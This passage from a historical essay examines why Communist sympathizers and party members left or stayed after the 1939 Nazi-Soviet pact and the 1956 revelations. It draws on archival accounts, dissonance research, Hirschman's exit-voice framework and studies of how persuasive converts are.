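This fits the difference between supporting a cause and supporting an organization rather well. The pact tested people's trust in the Soviet Union, but an anti-fascist could tell himself that Stalin was buying time. The new line drove British sympathizers away because it required them to stop supporting the fight against Hitler, which was why they had worked with the Communists in the first place.

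Clarke's witnesses are mostly authors and editors, though, and they may not have believed what they published in wartime. A British writer who hoped in 1941 that Stalin would fight Hitler had a practical reason to be polite about him. The distinction also matters less for the United States, where the party had no American war to support and the public heard about the pact and the new line at nearly the same time.

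Gollancz's doubts were also older than the pact. In the winter of 1938 he wrote to the author Leonard Woolf that tolerance and free discussion mattered most of all, and admitted that he had defended their suppression in the Soviet Union on the grounds that the end justified the means. A few months later he postponed a book by Woolf that criticized Stalin, because he thought opponents of an alliance with Moscow would quote it. He accepted these compromises for the sake of unity against Hitler. Once the party gave up that aim, he had no reason to keep accepting them, but he still took until the following spring to publish his attack.

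### Two American fronts

The American League for Peace and Democracy was much larger than the Left Book Club on paper. It began in 1933 as the American League Against War and Fascism, a coalition of Communists, pacifists and other groups on the left. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, sent a letter of welcome to its congress in January 1939. *The Communist Party USA in the Post-World War II Era* reports that the League claimed four million affiliates that month. Yoder (2000), in *American League for Peace and Democracy Collected Records*, describes a "paper membership of several million". Other claims ran as high as seven million, but only about 20,000 people paid dues to the League directly. The rest belonged to affiliated groups such as trade unions.

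The League's first serious losses came long before the pact. Within a year of the founding, Communists broke up a Socialist demonstration in New York. The Socialist groups and most of the pacifists then left, as did the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. Many of the people who found it hardest to work with Communists had therefore left years before 1939, and those who remained were likely to be more forgiving than the original membership. The early losses were a response to how the Communists behaved rather than to a reversal, since the League still opposed war and fascism.

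Until August 1939 the League campaigned for *collective security*, meaning joint action by peaceful countries against aggressors. The Communists could not hold that position after the pact, and the League disbanded. Nobody can calculate its defection rate, because it disbanded before its members had to decide whether to resign. A hidden principal can therefore lose a whole front without any of its allies publicly breaking with it. The loss was also smaller than four million people, since most of them had never really belonged to the League.

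The League of American Writers, which Communists set up in 1935, survived until 1943. At first it avoided the subject of the pact. *A Letter To The L. A. W* (1939), an open letter dated 5 October, complained that a body with a position on every important issue had published nothing about the pact, the war or the partition of Poland. In June the League had called the Soviet Union "the most consistent defender of peace". The letter appeared in Partisan Review, which had broken with the Communists two years earlier and was hostile to them, but anyone could check whether the League had issued a statement. Silence also helped the League, because a member looking for a reason to resign had no new declaration to object to.

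Malcolm Cowley, a critic who had helped found the League and served as one of its officers, stayed for almost a year after the pact. In early 1940 he told the critic Edmund Wilson that he felt alone and unsupported and wanted to get out of everything. He announced his resignation that August, then withdrew to his Connecticut farmhouse and decided to stay out of public political debate. He told his friend Kenneth Burke that leaving was like leaving a church.

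Cowley's exit does not fit neatly into either of the usual categories, because he left openly but did not devote himself to fighting the people he had left. This was much less dangerous for the Communists than what Gollancz did, although both men would appear on a simple list of resignations.

### What journalists reported

TIME's *RADICALS*, published in the months after the pact, reported that fellow travelers had left "in droves" while the party's rank and file stayed. It drew on a writer in The Nation who had heard loyal members recite Lenin's saying that only the steadfast hold on when history's train takes a sharp bend. It also reported that three Communists had just left the party, including the critic Granville Hicks.

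TIME gave no count to support this, and its article, which called The Nation "pinko", was hardly neutral. But a magazine so hostile to the party would presumably have liked to report that party members were deserting. By the rule of augmentation, its admission that they were not should count as stronger evidence than its remark about the fellow travelers, though calling Communists stubborn may also have been a way to make them look fanatical. Hicks's case shows that the line between members and sympathizers was not sharp. He was a party member, but he was also a writer, and in Philadelphia too it was largely the intellectuals who left.

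The journalist Benjamin Stolberg gave a more dramatic account in the New York Herald Tribune that November. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency summarized his main claims about Jewish members in *Red-nazi Pact Driving Many Jews out of Party Here, Stolberg Reports* (1939). An unnamed former high party official told Stolberg that all except the die-hards were rushing out of the party, and that for each member who left openly, "dozens, even hundreds" dropped out quietly. Stolberg also reported that it had become unsafe to defend the pact in garment shops with mostly Jewish workers, and that angry workers were breaking up Communist street meetings in parts of New York.

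American Communism did not collapse, despite the title of Stolberg's series, "The Collapse of American Communism". His informant had himself resigned over the pact and may have wanted to believe that many others felt the same. The workers who broke up street meetings may not have been party members.

Quiet departures could plausibly have far outnumbered public ones. If the party shrank by between a sixth and a third, it lost between 11,000 and 22,000 people. If 200 of them resigned publicly, which is only a guess, then about 55 to 110 left quietly for each one who did so publicly. Even if the true ratio was ten to one, a historian who relied on public statements would miss most of the people who left.

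The reports about Jewish members bear directly on what people were loyal to. Jews had the most obvious reason to worry about Hitler, and some had joined the party mainly for that reason. *The Zig-Zag Left* cites the historian Henry Srebrnik, who argues that the party's stand against fascists at home was an important part of its appeal to British Jews. Bob Darke, writing in 1951, thought that Jews in London's East End bought Communist literature in recognition of the party's work against antisemitism, not because they were Communists.

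In Stolberg's account, Jewish Communists in New York were the first to leave, as one would expect, but many of the Philadelphia Communists who stayed were also Jewish. In 1945 voters in Mile End, in London's Jewish East End, elected the Communist Phil Piratin to Parliament. By then six years had passed and the Red Army had helped to destroy Nazi Germany, so the election may show that people came back rather than that they stayed. Still, it suggests that a personal stake in the cause was not enough to produce a lasting break.

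### Other reasons for leaving

Governments were also making it harder to be a Communist. The Roosevelt administration imprisoned Earl Browder, the American party's leader, for passport fraud, and in 1940 the party dropped its formal affiliation with the Comintern to avoid regulation, as the encyclopedia entry *Communist Party, United States of America* explains. The British government closed the *Daily Worker* in January 1941. The French government banned its Communist Party in September 1939, so French membership figures from these years don't show whether people left out of disillusion or fear of arrest.

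It is hard to say which way this pressure biases the comparison. A schoolteacher with a job to protect might leave a party she still believed in. But *Problems and Crises* describes the police clubbing antiwar demonstrators in front of the Supreme Court, and such treatment seems to have strengthened the loyalty of those who stayed. The pressure also fell more heavily on party members than on book club subscribers. If it mainly frightened people away, the proportion of members who stayed is even more impressive.

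Communist parties lost members constantly, even in quiet years. Thorpe, in *The Membership of the Communist Party of Great Britain, 1920–1945*, finds very high turnover for much of the period. Many women, most of them wives of locked-out miners, joined the British party during the 1926 lockout, and most had left by the end of 1927. The lockout that had brought them in was over, and no reversal by the party drove them out.

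Thorpe also gives reason for caution about blaming a fall in membership on a change of line. Historians used to say that the policy of "class against class" drove people out of the British party in the late 1920s. The archives show that by the time the Comintern announced the policy, membership had already fallen back to its level before the General Strike of 1926. It would be easy to make the same mistake about 1939. Thorpe's figures show that the British party grew quickly until the end of 1938 and levelled off in January, seven months before the pact. Some of what looks like the effect of the reversal may have happened because the party had already run out of recruits.

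Some people also had far more to lose by leaving than others. A club member could cancel a subscription by post, but a party member might lose most of his friends, and an organizer might lose his income as well. If sympathizers left in greater numbers, it may simply be because they had less to lose.

Finally, Gollancz, Cowley, Hicks and Mann all wrote or published for a living, so their cases share the bias of the defectors' memoirs.

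### How strongly people believed, and in what

Gregory and Flores describe the party as a disciplined organization that demanded strenuous commitments and often expelled members, whereas the Left Book Club asked only for the price of a book. If the people who gave the most had been the most likely to leave, the party should have lost members faster than the club. It seems to have lost them more slowly, even using the higher estimate of American losses and allowing for the war's effects on the club. If sincerity is measured by sacrifice, this is evidence against the claim that the most sincere allies were the most likely to defect.

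But party members and club members differed in what they were attached to as well as in how much they gave. None of these figures separates keen anti-fascists from lukewarm ones within either group, so the fairest test available is to compare individuals. Pollitt and Gollancz both cared enough about defeating Hitler to quarrel with the Communist line over it. Pollitt, who had made his career in the party, submitted. Gollancz had his own firm and belonged to the Labour Party, and he published a pamphlet against the line. Two cases prove very little, but the men's other loyalties might explain why they acted differently, whereas the strength of their anti-fascism does not.

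Strength of belief may have mattered more for how people left. Someone who had joined a front casually could stop going to meetings and would hardly bother to denounce it. Someone who had spent years defending the Communists and keeping quiet about his objections for the sake of the cause had more to be angry about. Gollancz fits this description, but Cowley had been deeply involved too, and he mostly wanted to be left alone. On this evidence, strong belief made a public break possible but not likely.

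The losses also suggest that loyalties could change. At least 46,000 Americans had joined the party since 1933, most of them during its anti-fascist years, and a large share were apparently still members in 1941. Whatever their reasons for joining, they had found other reasons to stay through four years of meetings, strikes and friendships. A hidden principal that recruits through a cover cause may therefore face its greatest risk from allies who have believed in the cause for years but never come to depend on the organization.

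## Why some committed people break and others explain the reversal away

In October 1939, a Communist who had joined the party to oppose Hitler believed that fascism was the main enemy and that the party was usually right, but the party now said fascism was secondary. She could keep believing that fascism was the main enemy and leave, or stay and find an explanation of the Nazi-Soviet pact that removed the contradiction. She could also stay, feel uneasy and say nothing, and the membership register would not distinguish her from members who agreed.

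The best-known psychological account of this problem is Leon Festinger's. In 1957 he proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called *cognitive dissonance*, when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done. People can reduce it by changing whichever belief is easiest to change. Supporters can't undo four years of meetings, so their opinion of the pact may be the easiest thing to change. If Festinger was right, the claim that the most sincere allies are the most likely to break may be backwards, because the people who gave the most would have the strongest motive to decide that the party had been right all along.

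### Paid to call a dull task interesting

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the theory on male psychology students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it, then half an hour giving square pegs quarter turns. The experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant could not come, and offered to hire them to tell the next participant, a young woman who secretly worked for the researchers, that the session had been fun. He paid some of these students $1 and the others $20. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

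Students who had not talked to the young woman gave an average rating of −0.45. Those paid $20 to praise the tasks averaged −0.05, which was not reliably different from the first group's rating, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained this with a ratio, D / (D + C), where D is the total weight of the things that clash with what a person said and C is the total weight of the things that fit with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dullness of the tasks has a weight of 4. If a $1 payment has a weight of 1, dissonance is 4/5, or 0.8. If a $20 payment has a weight of 12, dissonance is 4/16, or 0.25. The student paid $20 can tell himself that he did it for the money, but the student paid $1 has no such excuse, so he comes to think that the tasks were rather interesting. An unpaid volunteer for a front would also lack that excuse.

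The averages cover only 60 of the 71 students. The researchers dropped five who had become suspicious, three who refused the job, two who told the young woman that they had been hired to praise a boring experiment, and one who demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. The last six did in a small way what a defector does, so the famous result describes only students who went along.

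Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse rather than how much they were paid. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such test, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for higher tuition fees at their own university. Experimenters told some students they were free to decline and simply instructed others to write, while a third group wrote about something neutral.

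On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, students who were told they could refuse averaged 2.60 afterwards, students who were not told so averaged 2.66, and the group with the neutral topic averaged 2.14. The theory, as most psychologists understood it, predicted clearly more support in the first group, because those students had chosen to write the essay and had nobody else to hold responsible. Instead, arguing against their own view moved students by about half a point whether or not they felt free to refuse, and left them firmly opposed to higher fees. Debaters likewise drifted toward the sides that organizers assigned them.

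Vaidis and colleagues kept the students who refused to write or who argued the other way, and the result was the same with or without them. Earlier researchers had usually excluded such people, which makes the effect look larger, because people with the strongest opinions are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change their minds.

Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than the others. But among those who were free to refuse, the most conflicted ended up least favorable to the policy. This fits poorly with the idea that discomfort pushes people to change their minds, although students who had already changed their minds may have stopped feeling uncomfortable before they were asked about it. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the study to settle that question.

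Critics replied that the students who simply received the instruction still felt moderately free, so the two groups were too similar. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that the comparison group had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, yet the researchers still reported the expected effect. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments, many with only ten or twenty people per condition, too few to estimate a modest effect well. They agree that their result does not refute the theory. The result also leaves the comparison between $1 and $20 untested, since nobody varied the payment.

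### The flood that did not come

The other famous study supporting dissonance theory looks much more like the Communist case. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, her followers decided that their own goodness had saved the world, and they began seeking converts, whom they had previously avoided.

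Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been looking for converts all along. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, sent out press releases in August and September, and lost his job at a university health center after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also interfered with the group. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax.

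Kelly goes further and accuses the three psychologists of knowing that their claims were false. His account of what the group did could be right even if that accusation is wrong. Other research also supports his doubts about the general pattern. A 1962 study of a Pentecostal group found no burst of recruiting after a predicted apocalypse did not happen, and a 1983 study of a Baha'i group found that a failed prediction reduced the group's size and enthusiasm.

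Scholars who consider such groups resilient may have been misled, because a sect that lasted is easier to study than one that vanished. Kelly reviewed five cases that an influential 1985 survey had cited as examples of survival. Two of the groups had broken up immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody could verify what happened to a fourth. The literature on Communism has the opposite bias because it includes many defectors' memoirs.

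Some of Martin's followers stayed in the flying saucer and occult circles that many of them had belonged to before they met her. Like people who left the organization but not the cause, in the terms used for the Popular Front, they gave up the prophet but kept most of the beliefs that had brought them to her.

Dissonance research still supports two modest findings. People feel uncomfortable when they argue against what they think, and their views shift a little toward whatever they have been arguing. The better evidence no longer supports the idea that freely committing to a belief is enough to make people defend it harder when events contradict it. Many Communists plainly did explain the pact away, but they had help from friends, newspapers and party teachers, which a student alone in a laboratory cubicle does not have.

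### When commitment makes the reaction worse

Other research suggests that commitment can make people angrier. In *The Influence of Prior Commitment to an Institution on Reactions to Perceived Unfairness*, Joel Brockner, Tom Tyler and Rochelle Cooper-Schneider (1992) studied employees who had kept their jobs when their company laid off others, and citizens who had dealt with the police or the courts. In both groups, the people who reacted most negatively were those who had been highly committed to the institution and then felt that it had acted unfairly.

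Their explanation was that people read fair treatment as a sign that a group respects them. Someone who hardly cares about belonging to a company can shrug off an unfair decision, but someone who thinks of the company as her own is likely to feel insulted. A writer who has lent her name to a committee for three years could feel the same way if she finds it campaigning for something else without having asked her.

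The researchers measured commitment and perceived fairness but did not assign them, so some other trait may explain why certain people scored high on commitment and low on fairness. People who start near the top of a scale also have further to fall, so an enthusiast whose support drops sharply may still be no more hostile than a colleague who never liked the company. The study measured attitudes and intentions in ordinary workplaces and courts, and no participant had to choose between a cause and their friends.

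Yany Grégoire, Thomas Tripp and Renaud Legoux (2009) studied something closer to a public break in *When Customer Love Turns into Lasting Hate*. Over about two months, they repeatedly surveyed people who had posted complaints about companies on consumer websites. On average, the desire for revenge faded while the desire to avoid the company grew. Among customers who had felt close to the company before the trouble, the desire for revenge faded more slowly and the desire to avoid the company grew faster. In an additional experiment on apologies and compensation, these formerly close customers were more willing than others to be won back.

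Everyone in the survey had already complained in public, so the study can show that loyal customers hold grudges longer than others once they have complained, but not that they are more likely to complain in the first place. A company's most devoted customers might usually forgive it, with only an angry few complaining online. The memoirs of ex-Communists have the same limitation, because they come only from people who left. The stakes are also far lower for customers, since someone who falls out with an airline can fly with another.

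Both studies also concern people who thought that they or others had been treated unfairly. A change of policy may not feel like unfair treatment. Stan Wax, one of the Philadelphia Communists who stayed, disliked the new line and the way the party had handled it, but he did not feel that the party had wronged him. If unfairness turns commitment into anger, bitter breaks after a reversal should be more common among people who feel used than among those who only think their leaders have made a mistake.

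### Staying to argue

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a different reason why committed people may seem to accept a change they dislike. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished between leaving an organization that is getting worse (*exit*) and complaining and trying to change it (*voice*). *Loyalty* is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to try voice first. A loyal member may think her objections will eventually succeed, or fear that the party will get even worse without people like her.

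On this view, loyalty delays departure but does not necessarily prevent it. A count of the remaining members six months after a reversal would include loyal members who had accepted the new line and others who were still arguing against it or waiting for it to change back. The same view also gives a reason to expect long delays before the angriest departures, such as Gollancz's.

Hirschman also noticed that people cannot always escape an organization's effects by leaving it. An anti-fascist who left the Communist Party in 1939, for example, still lived in a country where the party was campaigning against the war. Hirschman argued that for a person in that position, leaving tends to mean denouncing the organization and fighting it from outside. An ally committed to the cause therefore has a motive to break publicly that someone who only misses her former friends does not.

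Communist parties left little room for voice. Members could argue before a decision, but afterwards they had to carry it out and defend it, and Hirschman listed totalitarian parties among the groups that punish both leaving and complaining. The French sociologist Edgar Morin, a party member from 1942 to 1951, explained his own silence in a statement quoted at length in *The Crisis in Communism*, a 1957 article in Partisan Review. He had known about Stalinist crimes but never denounced them. He feared that attacking the diseased part of the movement would damage the healthy part, and he thought that only the worldwide victory of the revolution could bring a thaw. He also wrote of a "fear of being alone". He stayed until the party expelled him.

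Hirschman's scheme classifies behavior, and it is hard to test on historical cases. If a historian calls a man loyal because he stayed, loyalty cannot explain why he stayed. Morin's two reasons were also quite different. One was a judgment about what would help the cause, and the other was that he could not bear to lose his companions.

### How Philadelphia's Communists explained the pact

The interviews in *Problems and Crises, 1939–1956* show how members dealt with the contradiction from day to day. Most already distrusted newspapers because they had seen reporters invent stories about strikers and outside agitators. This gave them some reason to doubt the same papers' attacks on the Soviet Union over the pact. Criticism from liberal magazines like The Nation was harder to dismiss because these magazines often took the Communists' side. Members fell back on an old Bolshevik suspicion of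 intellectuals, the people who read such magazines.

They also talked the problem through with people who wanted to reach the same answer. Meyer Weiner discussed the pact with his wife and a party veteran who had influenced him until, as he put it, they had worked it through to their own satisfaction. Tessie Kramer said she managed to rationalize it after endless hours of debate. Well-known Communist artists persuaded another member at a party summer camp. Nobody in this account faced the contradiction alone for long, which may be why we learn so little about it from laboratory studies of isolated students.

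The explanations were plausible. Several members thought Western governments had left the Soviet Union isolated and that it was entitled to protect itself, even by making a pact with the devil. Eight of those interviewed remembered small qualms but thought the decision basically sound. Otto Kramer accepted it as self-defense but believed the party went too far by treating a necessity as a virtue. Sam Katz said, "My mind triumphed over my heart." The argument hardly mattered to Mark Greenly, because he had to decide whose side he was on.

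Daily work left little time for doubt. A section organizer had grievances to pursue and meetings to attend, and most of this work still seemed to help working people even after Stalin signed the treaty. He worked beside comrades who had shared difficulty and sometimes danger with him. Leaving would have meant abandoning them over a distant decision that none of them had made. *Problems and Crises* describes this as choosing loyalty over conscience, and adds that most people would do the same.

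The party had trained its members to think of politics in military terms, so they could interpret their discomfort with a confusing order as a test of discipline and assume that the facts justifying it would come out later. Wax believed that only fair-weather friends had deserted and that the true of heart remained. This belief is very hard to refute from inside the party, because members can take every departure as confirmation. Wax was still uncomfortable. He could not discuss his doubts with his party friends, whom he liked and respected, and he remembered the pact as his first feeling of defeat.

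These people were speaking decades later and had plenty of time to tidy up their reasons. Some may have felt worse in 1939 than they remembered, or thought about it less. Weiner and Tessie Kramer seem to have changed their minds, while Wax kept his doubts and stayed because of his friends and his confidence in the Soviet Union. A hidden principal would see active members in both cases, but only Wax had a grievance that another shock might revive.

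### What recruits knew when they joined

Whether a reversal looks like a betrayal depends partly on what a person thought she had joined. The political scientist Gabriel Almond investigated this in *The Appeals of Communism* (1954). His team first analyzed Communist publications and distinguished the *exoteric* doctrine that the party presented to the public from the *esoteric* doctrine of its inner circle. The esoteric doctrine was about power, and under it, public aims such as peace, jobs and the fight against fascism were tactics that the party could change when the situation changed.

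The team then interviewed 221 former Communists from the United States, Britain, France and Italy. According to Wilson's (1955) review in *Sociology and Education*, the group included workers and middle-class people, high officials and ordinary members, and people who had joined both before the Popular Front and later. American psychoanalysts also supplied 35 case histories of Communist patients.

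Almond found that most recruits had joined with the public version in mind and knew little about the inner one. They usually learned it later, if at all, in party schools and as they rose in the organization. A member who had absorbed the inner version, which treated alliances as temporary, would not be very surprised by the pact, but a recent recruit who had taken the speeches about Hitler literally would be. *Problems and Crises* cites Almond for the point that people who joined during the Popular Front and stayed outside the inner group had absorbed less Bolshevik doctrine and were probably less active.

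His former Communists gave a mix of reasons for leaving. Some objected to the party's policies, including the pact. Others resented how the party had treated them or people they knew, or had tired of its demands on their careers and families. They often decided slowly, accumulating grievances until something fairly small made them leave. The event that a former member names as her reason may therefore be only the last of several.

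Almond interviewed only people who had left the party. Because his sample had no members who knew the inner doctrine and stayed, it cannot show how much that knowledge reduced the chance of leaving. Wilson notes that the team did not claim statistical validity. The interviews also took place in the early Cold War, when an American ex-Communist had good reason to say that the party had deceived him. Even so, Almond's sample was much better than most of what was available at the time. The CIA's *Voluntary Defection from the Communist Party* (1954), a study meant to help the agency encourage defections, relied on the writings of fifteen people, fourteen of them intellectuals.

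The CIA study's short biographies date most of the breaks in its fifteen cases, and surprisingly, none came in the months just after the Nazi-Soviet pact. Arthur Koestler and the American courier Whittaker Chambers both left in 1938, while the British organizer Bob Darke stayed through the pact and left in 1951, after eighteen years of membership. The study does not date the journalist Louis Fischer's break, but he later named the pact as his turning point. Darke thought he had joined and left for the same reason. He still wanted freedom and justice, but had concluded that he could not work for them inside the party.

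### The shock of 1956

On 25 February 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a closed session of the Communist Party's congress that Stalin had tortured and killed innocent people, many of them loyal Communists. Western newspapers published the text that June, including the American Communist Party's own paper, the Daily Worker. In November Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary.

*Problems and Crises* reports that the American party had already shrunk from 54,174 members in early 1950 to 24,796 in early 1953, partly because of prosecutions and loyalty oaths and partly because the party removed people it did not trust. Some of those who remained had lost their jobs or hidden under false names, and Philadelphia had dismissed 26 teachers who refused to answer questions about their politics. The historian Maurice Isserman estimated that three quarters of the members quit within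 a year or so of the events of 1956, whereas between a sixth and a third had left over the Nazi-Soviet Pact. Other historians put the party at only about 3,000 people by 1958.

The British party lost roughly a quarter of its members, falling from about 33,000 in early 1956 to about 25,000 two years later. British Communists had read the same speech and seen the same invasion, so those events alone cannot explain why the American party lost three quarters of its members. British members had suffered nothing like the American prosecutions, and many still held trade union posts where their work went on much as before. The American party had lost most of its influence in the unions by then and had much less work to keep its members busy.

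Even so, the shock reached people whom the pact had not, partly because the defenses that had worked in 1939 now failed. Members could not blame a hostile press for a speech that the head of the Soviet party had given and their own newspaper had printed, nor could they call it a clever maneuver against an enemy. Party discipline had taught them to wait for information that would justify a confusing order, but this time the information condemned the leader they had defended. Hungary then made it hard to believe that the crimes had ended with Stalin.

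It also mattered who the victims were. The pact had betrayed a cause, but Khrushchev was describing what the movement had done to its own faithful members, which is close to the kind of unfairness that Brockner and his colleagues studied. One Philadelphia man who had been in the party for twenty years wanted it to discuss whether it should dissolve. When a local leader responded by spreading rumors that he was unstable and anti-Communist, the member thought of László Rajk, a Hungarian Communist whose own party had executed him after a rigged trial. Others were troubled that they might have executed innocent people themselves if they had been in power.

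In 1939 a man could keep his friends by staying in the party, but in 1956 many of his friends were leaving or arguing about whether to leave, so loyalty to them was no longer a clear reason to stay. Most of the district's leaders sided with the reformers. The ties that keep people in an organization can therefore also lead them to leave it, and a principal that depends on friendship to retain its members risks losing them in groups.

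The reformers behaved much as Hirschman would expect. They first tried voice, which for a few months in 1956 was unusually free. Ruth Shapiro felt "relief from bondage" as the myth of Stalin collapsed, and enjoyed the new openness until the party's old guard fought back. Once it was clear the old guard would win, people left. In Britain the historians E. P. Thompson and John Saville started a journal of dissent inside the party that summer, refused an order to close it, and resigned after the party suspended them. They remained socialists and went on publishing.

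Several people in Philadelphia pointed to causes other than the speech and the invasion. "It wasn't Hungary that was the key," said Sally Turpin, who was more annoyed that the party kept sending white members into Black neighborhoods to sell its newspaper. A Black activist resigned in disgust because Jewish Communists were selling their houses and leaving her neighborhood as it changed. Al Rein had growing children and trouble keeping a job, and was mostly exhausted. Many members were in their forties, with no pension and no qualifications for professional work. The party had also lost nearly every political fight it had entered since 1948. The speech may simply have given some members who were already close to leaving a respectable occasion to do so.

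The departures of 1956 are strong evidence for the claim about sincere allies, and better evidence than anything from 1939. The people who had stayed in the party through the McCarthy years had proved their commitment by any ordinary standard, and most of them then left. But the less committed had mostly gone already, so nobody can check whether they would have left at an even higher rate. The British party kept about three quarters of its members, who had sacrificed less to belong. This comparison favors the claim, but the two parties' circumstances were too different for it to settle the question.

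Members' loyalties are a little easier to trace. *Problems and Crises* identifies twelve second-generation Jewish Americans in its sample who belonged to the Popular Front generation. All twelve broke with the party in the mid-1950s after failing to reform it, and most were still firmly socialist more than twenty years later. George Charney, another Communist of that generation, thought his contemporaries took the news so hard because they had held greater illusions about Soviet justice. Their commitment to the party lasted seventeen years after the pact but apparently never replaced the ideals that had led them to join. Those who stayed came from every generation and class, with hardly any pattern, so the date someone joined is a weak guide to whether they would stay.

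Harry Pollitt, who had resisted the new line in 1939, shows how much it could matter what a person was loyal to. He was in poor health when he gave up the leadership of the British party in 1956, but he stayed a member until he died and reportedly refused to take down his portrait of Stalin. Peter Fryer, the British Daily Worker's correspondent in Budapest, resigned when the paper would not print what he had seen there. He published a book about it within weeks.

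Fryer's kind of exit was the exception, at least in Philadelphia, where many members drifted away without announcing it. Ben Green stopped attending meetings and paying dues, then looked for a way to combine socialism with his Jewish identity. Otto Kramer said that the crisis had removed the "rock of faith" that supported him, but he did not become anti-Soviet or anti-Communist. The party lost nearly all the work these people used to do for it, though very few of them became witnesses for its opponents.

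## How much harm public defectors do

When a Communist stopped paying dues in 1939, the party lost her work. If she then attacked it in public, she might also persuade people who would have ignored an ordinary opponent, because she had once believed what the party taught. If the party had trusted her with secrets, she could reveal them. Few people could harm the party in all three ways. The party lost only the work of the Philadelphia members who drifted away in the 1950s, whereas a courier for Soviet intelligence might do work that anyone could do and still know enough to ruin dozens of people.

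Fellow travelers who defected usually had the credibility of former supporters but no secrets to reveal. Lewis Mumford, a well-known critic of architecture and cities, had mostly just let fronts print his name on their letterheads, according to Time's *The Revolt of the Intellectuals* (1941). He later counted this among "the shames of my life". Mumford could say that Communists had used him, but not who in Moscow had given which order. Keeping sponsors ignorant makes them sincere, and it also limits what they can reveal if they defect. Someone who had sat on a front's committee knew a little more, such as who kept the mailing list and which members always voted together.

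The loss of work showed quickly. Time reported that the New Masses, a Communist weekly, had lost its best writers and fallen back on invective and venomous cartoons. The unsigned article was by Whittaker Chambers, a former Communist who had spied for the Soviet Union until 1938 and so had reasons to make the revolt look complete. He claimed that by then even the dullest fellow traveler had seen the truth. But his own list of the party's literary allies included Donald Ogden Stewart, who led the League of American Writers until 1941, and Dashiell Hammett, who succeeded him.

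### Whether converts persuade

Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, asked people to judge a message against alcohol. The speaker was a former alcoholic in four versions and a lifelong teetotaler in a fifth. Two of the former alcoholic's versions had the same wording as the teetotaler's. Participants rated the former alcoholic and his message more favorably than the teetotaler and his in all four versions, and thought the message more persuasive. They preferred the former alcoholic when he spoke in the first person, and when he had once drunk far more than they did.

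That last result suggests that a devoted Communist would make a more effective defector than a casual one. But people only rated the message, and they can find a message persuasive without drinking less. A former alcoholic also has experience with alcohol that a teetotaler lacks, so his advantage may have come from that experience as much as from having changed sides.

Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), tested a real convert's messages on 727 American adults. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, had campaigned against genetically modified crops before announcing in 2013 that he had been wrong. One group watched him praise the crops for a minute and a half. Another watched a clip of about the same length in which he listed his former beliefs and corrected each one. A third watched a longer version in which he also explained that he changed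 his mind after noticing that he was defending science on climate change while rejecting it on crops.

Both conversion clips made his arguments seem stronger by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, and the longer clip did no better than the shorter one. This perceived strength accounted for a gain of 0.15 on the researchers' scale of attitudes toward the crops, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The clips' other estimated effects were slightly negative, and adding them in gives total gains of about 0.08 for the short clip and 0.13 for the long one, roughly a tenth and a sixth of a standard deviation. These gains are relative to the same man making a one-sided case, so they measure how much the conversion story adds, not how much a convert persuades in total.

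Viewers did not find Lynas noticeably more honest or trustworthy when he described his conversion. Lyons and colleagues concluded that he persuaded people through his arguments, not by winning admiration for admitting a mistake. Speakers who raise objections and answer them are usually more persuasive than speakers who ignore them, and a convert's story naturally takes that form. Someone who had never changed his mind could presumably get much of the same benefit by answering the same objections.

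The experiment was poorly suited to detecting an effect of credibility, though. The opening titles told every group that Lynas had written books about climate change, so his praise for modified crops was already surprising. Even in the group that saw the one-sided clip, 54 percent said he had changed his mind. The researchers also measured an argument's strength partly by asking whether it made people feel confident about the crops, which is close to asking about their attitude a second time.

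Credibility seems to matter more to a hostile audience. Conlin, Baker and Zhang, in *Facing the Strain*, found that messages from converts improved hesitant people's attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines. Among the most hesitant, the messages worked through the speaker's credibility, while among the mildly hesitant the effect depended on how much they mentally argued back. Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, in *Re-Routing Persuasion*, later found that converts improved unvaccinated adults' attitudes more than a one-sided appeal did, but did not directly reduce their resistance to getting vaccinated.

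None of these audiences resembled the readers of a political weekly in 1940. Most of Lynas's viewers knew little about modified crops and had no strong opinion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, Lyons says the study made him more hopeful about issues that ideology has not thoroughly polluted, but communism was not such an issue.

A hidden principal can damage a defector's reputation much more easily than it can refute her, so it matters to the principal whether people trust her or find her arguments good. American Communists attacked defectors' reputations. V. J. Jerome, who supervised the party's intellectuals, published a pamphlet that called its former allies arrogant slummers who had come to "cash in" on the movement's publicity. When Walter Krivitsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who had fled in 1937, began publishing what he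 knew, Communists announced that his real name was Schmelka Ginsburg. He had been born Samuel Ginsberg, but his name had no bearing on what he knew. If the vaccine studies are any guide, such attacks would work best on people who were still loyal, because they relied most on trust in the speaker.

Krivitsky had written in April 1939 that Stalin was seeking an agreement with Hitler. Four months later, the pact made him look much more reliable than his accusers. A reversal could therefore make people who had left long before it more dangerous.

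### From break to public attack

| Person | Break | Public attack |
|---|---|---|
| Willi Münzenberg | March 1939 | September 1939, six months later |
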